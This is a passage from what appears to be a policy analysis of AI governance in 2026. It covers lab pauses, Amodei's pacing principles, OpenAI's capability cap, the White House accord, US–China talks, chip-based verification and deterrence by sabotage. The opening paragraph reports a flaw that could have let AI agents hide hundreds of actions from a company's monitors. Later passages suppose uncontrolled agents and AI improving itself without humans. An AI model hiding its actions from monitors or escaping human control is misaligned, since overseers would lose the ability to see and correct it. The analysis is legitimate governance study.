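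Outsiders have seen slightly more of OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported in October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The reviewers were looking for flaws in the safeguards, not confirming that training had stopped.

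These checks might reassure a customer or an investor, but a rival government would have little reason to trust them. The pauses also fall well short of what Dasdan said would prove him wrong, a verifiable pause of at least twelve months by the major developers. His prediction that pauses would collapse is harder to judge. OpenAI restarted after fixing the flaws it had found, and there is no public evidence that a competitor's progress forced it to restart early.

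### Proposals for a legal limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, partly because progress had become much faster since the summer. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

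Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned these ideas into five principles for American law:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could forbid the release of a dangerous one.
- Independent evaluators would have the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work alongside bank staff.
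- The law would restrain AI systems from building more capable successors without human involvement.
- The law would deliberately slow the most capable models, either by capping the computing power that companies spend on improving them or by forbidding models above a given ability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second method.

He also wants a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

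OpenAI answered on the same day with a proposal for a movable cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before moving to each new level of ability. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the expense of human control over the future. Its proposal did not explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

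Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks both the scale and the order of Amodei's plan are wrong. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, believes that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he argues that the United States should pause first, to show Beijing it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

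They disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. If a few months of extra work at each stage is enough, the United States can slow down alone. If it takes years, even a law binding every American company would not be enough without Chinese cooperation. Neither has strong evidence for his estimate, because nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a different objection. Anthropic says that by competing at the frontier it can push the industry towards better practices. The blogger agrees that this happens, but argues that it also draws other companies into racing to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate.

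### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it morally binding, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

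On 3 December, US officials and the companies that signed the accord set dates for carrying it out, according to the Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

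The accord burdens its six signatories little because its known terms do not limit how capable a model may be or how fast anyone may build it, and they put no signatory at a disadvantage to the others. Auditors will provide some outside checking, though each company hires its own. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If so, the accord may matter most in lawsuits over accidents.

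At their summit in Washington a few days earlier, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also announced a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

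Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not explain what the guardrails are. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

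An incident channel does not require either country to build less, so each can join without knowing what the other is building. It could prevent a war if, for example, an American AI agent that nobody controlled attacked a Chinese network. Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that it had not ordered the attack, and could use the channel to try.

At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation or "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump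 asked Clayton to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations. The force's main task is to keep America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz.

China does not favour slowing down either, though its position sounds more cooperative. Xi wants international rules and has offered to help developing countries through open-source AI. Models that anyone can download are harder to restrict than those a company keeps on its own computers, so his offer would make some limits less effective.

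Nvidia also has an interest in fast development because it sells the chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until he resigned in November, disagreed with Amodei and Altman's view that the industry needed to slow down.

### Checking compliance through chips

An agreement could make rivals hold back a technology they both want if each could see that the other was complying. As with the nuclear caps, each side would comply because the other did, rather than because the technology had little military use.

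For AI, the most developed idea is to watch the specialised chips that train large models. Baker, who studied nuclear inspections for lessons that apply to AI, builds on a design by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. In outline, it works like this:

1. Governments record where every advanced AI chip goes after it leaves the factory, and declare the data centres that hold them.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training, in a form that its owner cannot alter.
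3. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and the settings.
4. Inspectors choose some chips at random, make sure nobody has tampered with them, and read the fingerprints.
5. The developer shows that the recorded run would have produced those fingerprints. A computer that both sides trust repeats small parts of the training to confirm it.
6. Inspectors then compare the size and type of the run with what the agreement allows. A fingerprint that the records cannot explain is evidence of cheating.

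The computer could report only whether the run was permitted, so inspectors would not learn the developer's methods. This would address the danger Coe and Vaynman identified.

Random checks can be efficient. Suppose a forbidden run used a fraction f of the declared chips, and every chip involved kept a fingerprint of it. Inspectors who tested n chips would catch the run with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

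If the run used 5% of the state's chips, testing 45 of the state's chips would give a 90% chance of detection, the same chance that the earlier two-state example required for the decisive weapon. If the run used only 1%, inspectors would have to test 230. These figures are invented, and they hold only if the state has declared all its chips. The tests would miss a run on secret chips entirely, just as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret buildings, so the register of chips matters more than the number tested.

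Much of this system does not yet exist. As of Baker's 2023 paper, the chip mechanisms still needed research to make them secure, affordable and able to protect private information. An agreement would also need an inspectorate with legal authority and a way to find undeclared chips. The reported terms of the White House accord and the US–China dialogue provide for none of these. Even a complete system would cover only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips.

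Baker nevertheless argues that, with preparation, the problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame. Almost all states told inspectors where their nuclear energy plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their nuclear bases. He estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as existing nuclear inspections, or less. But he admits that states currently give AI security lower priority than nuclear security, so they may be less willing to pay for inspections.

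American chip restrictions make it harder to track advanced chips. According to Rediff, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. A country that obtains chips despite such restrictions has a reason to hide them, and chips that a country makes itself would not appear in any register that American companies keep.

States might also comply in return for benefits. Wasil and colleagues point out that the agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons help their members use nuclear technology and chemistry peacefully, and suggest that parties to an AI agreement could share safe applications. This would appeal more to countries without frontier models than to the United States or China, whose restraint matters most.

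### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI work, proposed a harsher method in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They fear that the first state to build a vastly superior AI could dominate all the others. A rival that foresaw this would have strong reason to sabotage the project, first through spying and cyber attacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every state expected such sabotage, none would gain from racing ahead. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

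States would have reason to comply because rivals would prevent them from using what they built. The plan tries to make a bid for dominance useless, without needing AI itself to be useless. It does not require trust, and inspection would help but is not essential. To keep the threat from causing an accidental war, the three recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centres away from cities.

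Critics, including analysts at RAND, argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but under this plan it would have to strike first, based on intelligence about how close a rival's software was to a dangerous level. Intelligence agencies misjudged both the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iraq's weapons.

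Suppose, hypothetically, that one foreign project in ten is a real bid for dominance, and that a state's intelligence agencies flag 80% of such bids but also 20% of harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag 8 real bids and 18 harmless projects, so a state that attacked every flagged project would be wrong about 69% of the time. Better intelligence would reduce the errors, but states that feared sabotage would try to hide their work.

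Sabotage might also only delay a developer, since it can keep copies of its model in several places. A state that expected an attack might hurry to finish before it came. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous, so a threat to do it may not be believed and would then fail to deter. This is close to Sagan's commitment trap, in which a leader who has made a threat feels compelled to carry it out.

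The proposal also conflicts with verification through chips. Inspections require each state to declare where its data centres are, and a rival planning sabotage could use that list to choose targets. A state that took the threat seriously would therefore be less willing to accept inspectors. The threat might instead push states to accept inspections if they preferred them to being attacked, which seems more likely if inspectors could clear a suspected project quickly.

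### Limits on the most dangerous capabilities

Governments could also leave most of the technology alone and forbid only certain abilities. Amodei's preferred rule and OpenAI's movable cap both work this way. One of Baker's examples would require developers to stop training a model when its ability to attack computers reaches an agreed level on an objective test.

States would have reason to comply because each would give up only capabilities that it has little use for or that threaten it as much as anyone else. Low military usefulness would still matter, but for a particular capability rather than for AI as a whole. How well such limits work therefore depends on which capability they cover.

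Help with making biological weapons is the easiest case for limits on AI. A model that helped amateurs make them would mainly help weaker enemies of the United States narrow its military advantage. A government that wants no biological weapons loses almost nothing by requiring developers to block such help, apart from some inconvenience to legitimate biologists. For the same reason, the United States gave up little when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. A state with a secret biological weapons programme would have a reason to cheat, but it could still agree to stop private users from getting the same help.

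Cyber ability is much harder to limit because attackers and defenders both want it. Two months after restricting access to Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI launched a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical, according to a headline in Yicai. Governments may agree to keep such models away from criminals but are unlikely to give them up themselves.

Any rule based on a model's ability also needs a way to measure that ability. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity would also be a poor measure of danger, since a model can predict text well without being able to attack a network, and extra tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its score.

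AI that improves itself without human involvement may be both the most valuable capability and the most dangerous to its owner. A state that lost control of such a system might suffer as badly as its rivals, a reason for restraint that also applied to germ weapons. But a state that kept control could gain a very large lead. Amodei's waiting period is meant to reduce the danger without giving up the benefit. If a company trained two much stronger models a year, waits of 60 to 90 days each would total four to six months, about the lower estimate of the American lead over China. The actual delay would be shorter because people could work on the next model during the wait. Even so, Congress would find the rule easier to accept if Chinese developers had to wait as well.
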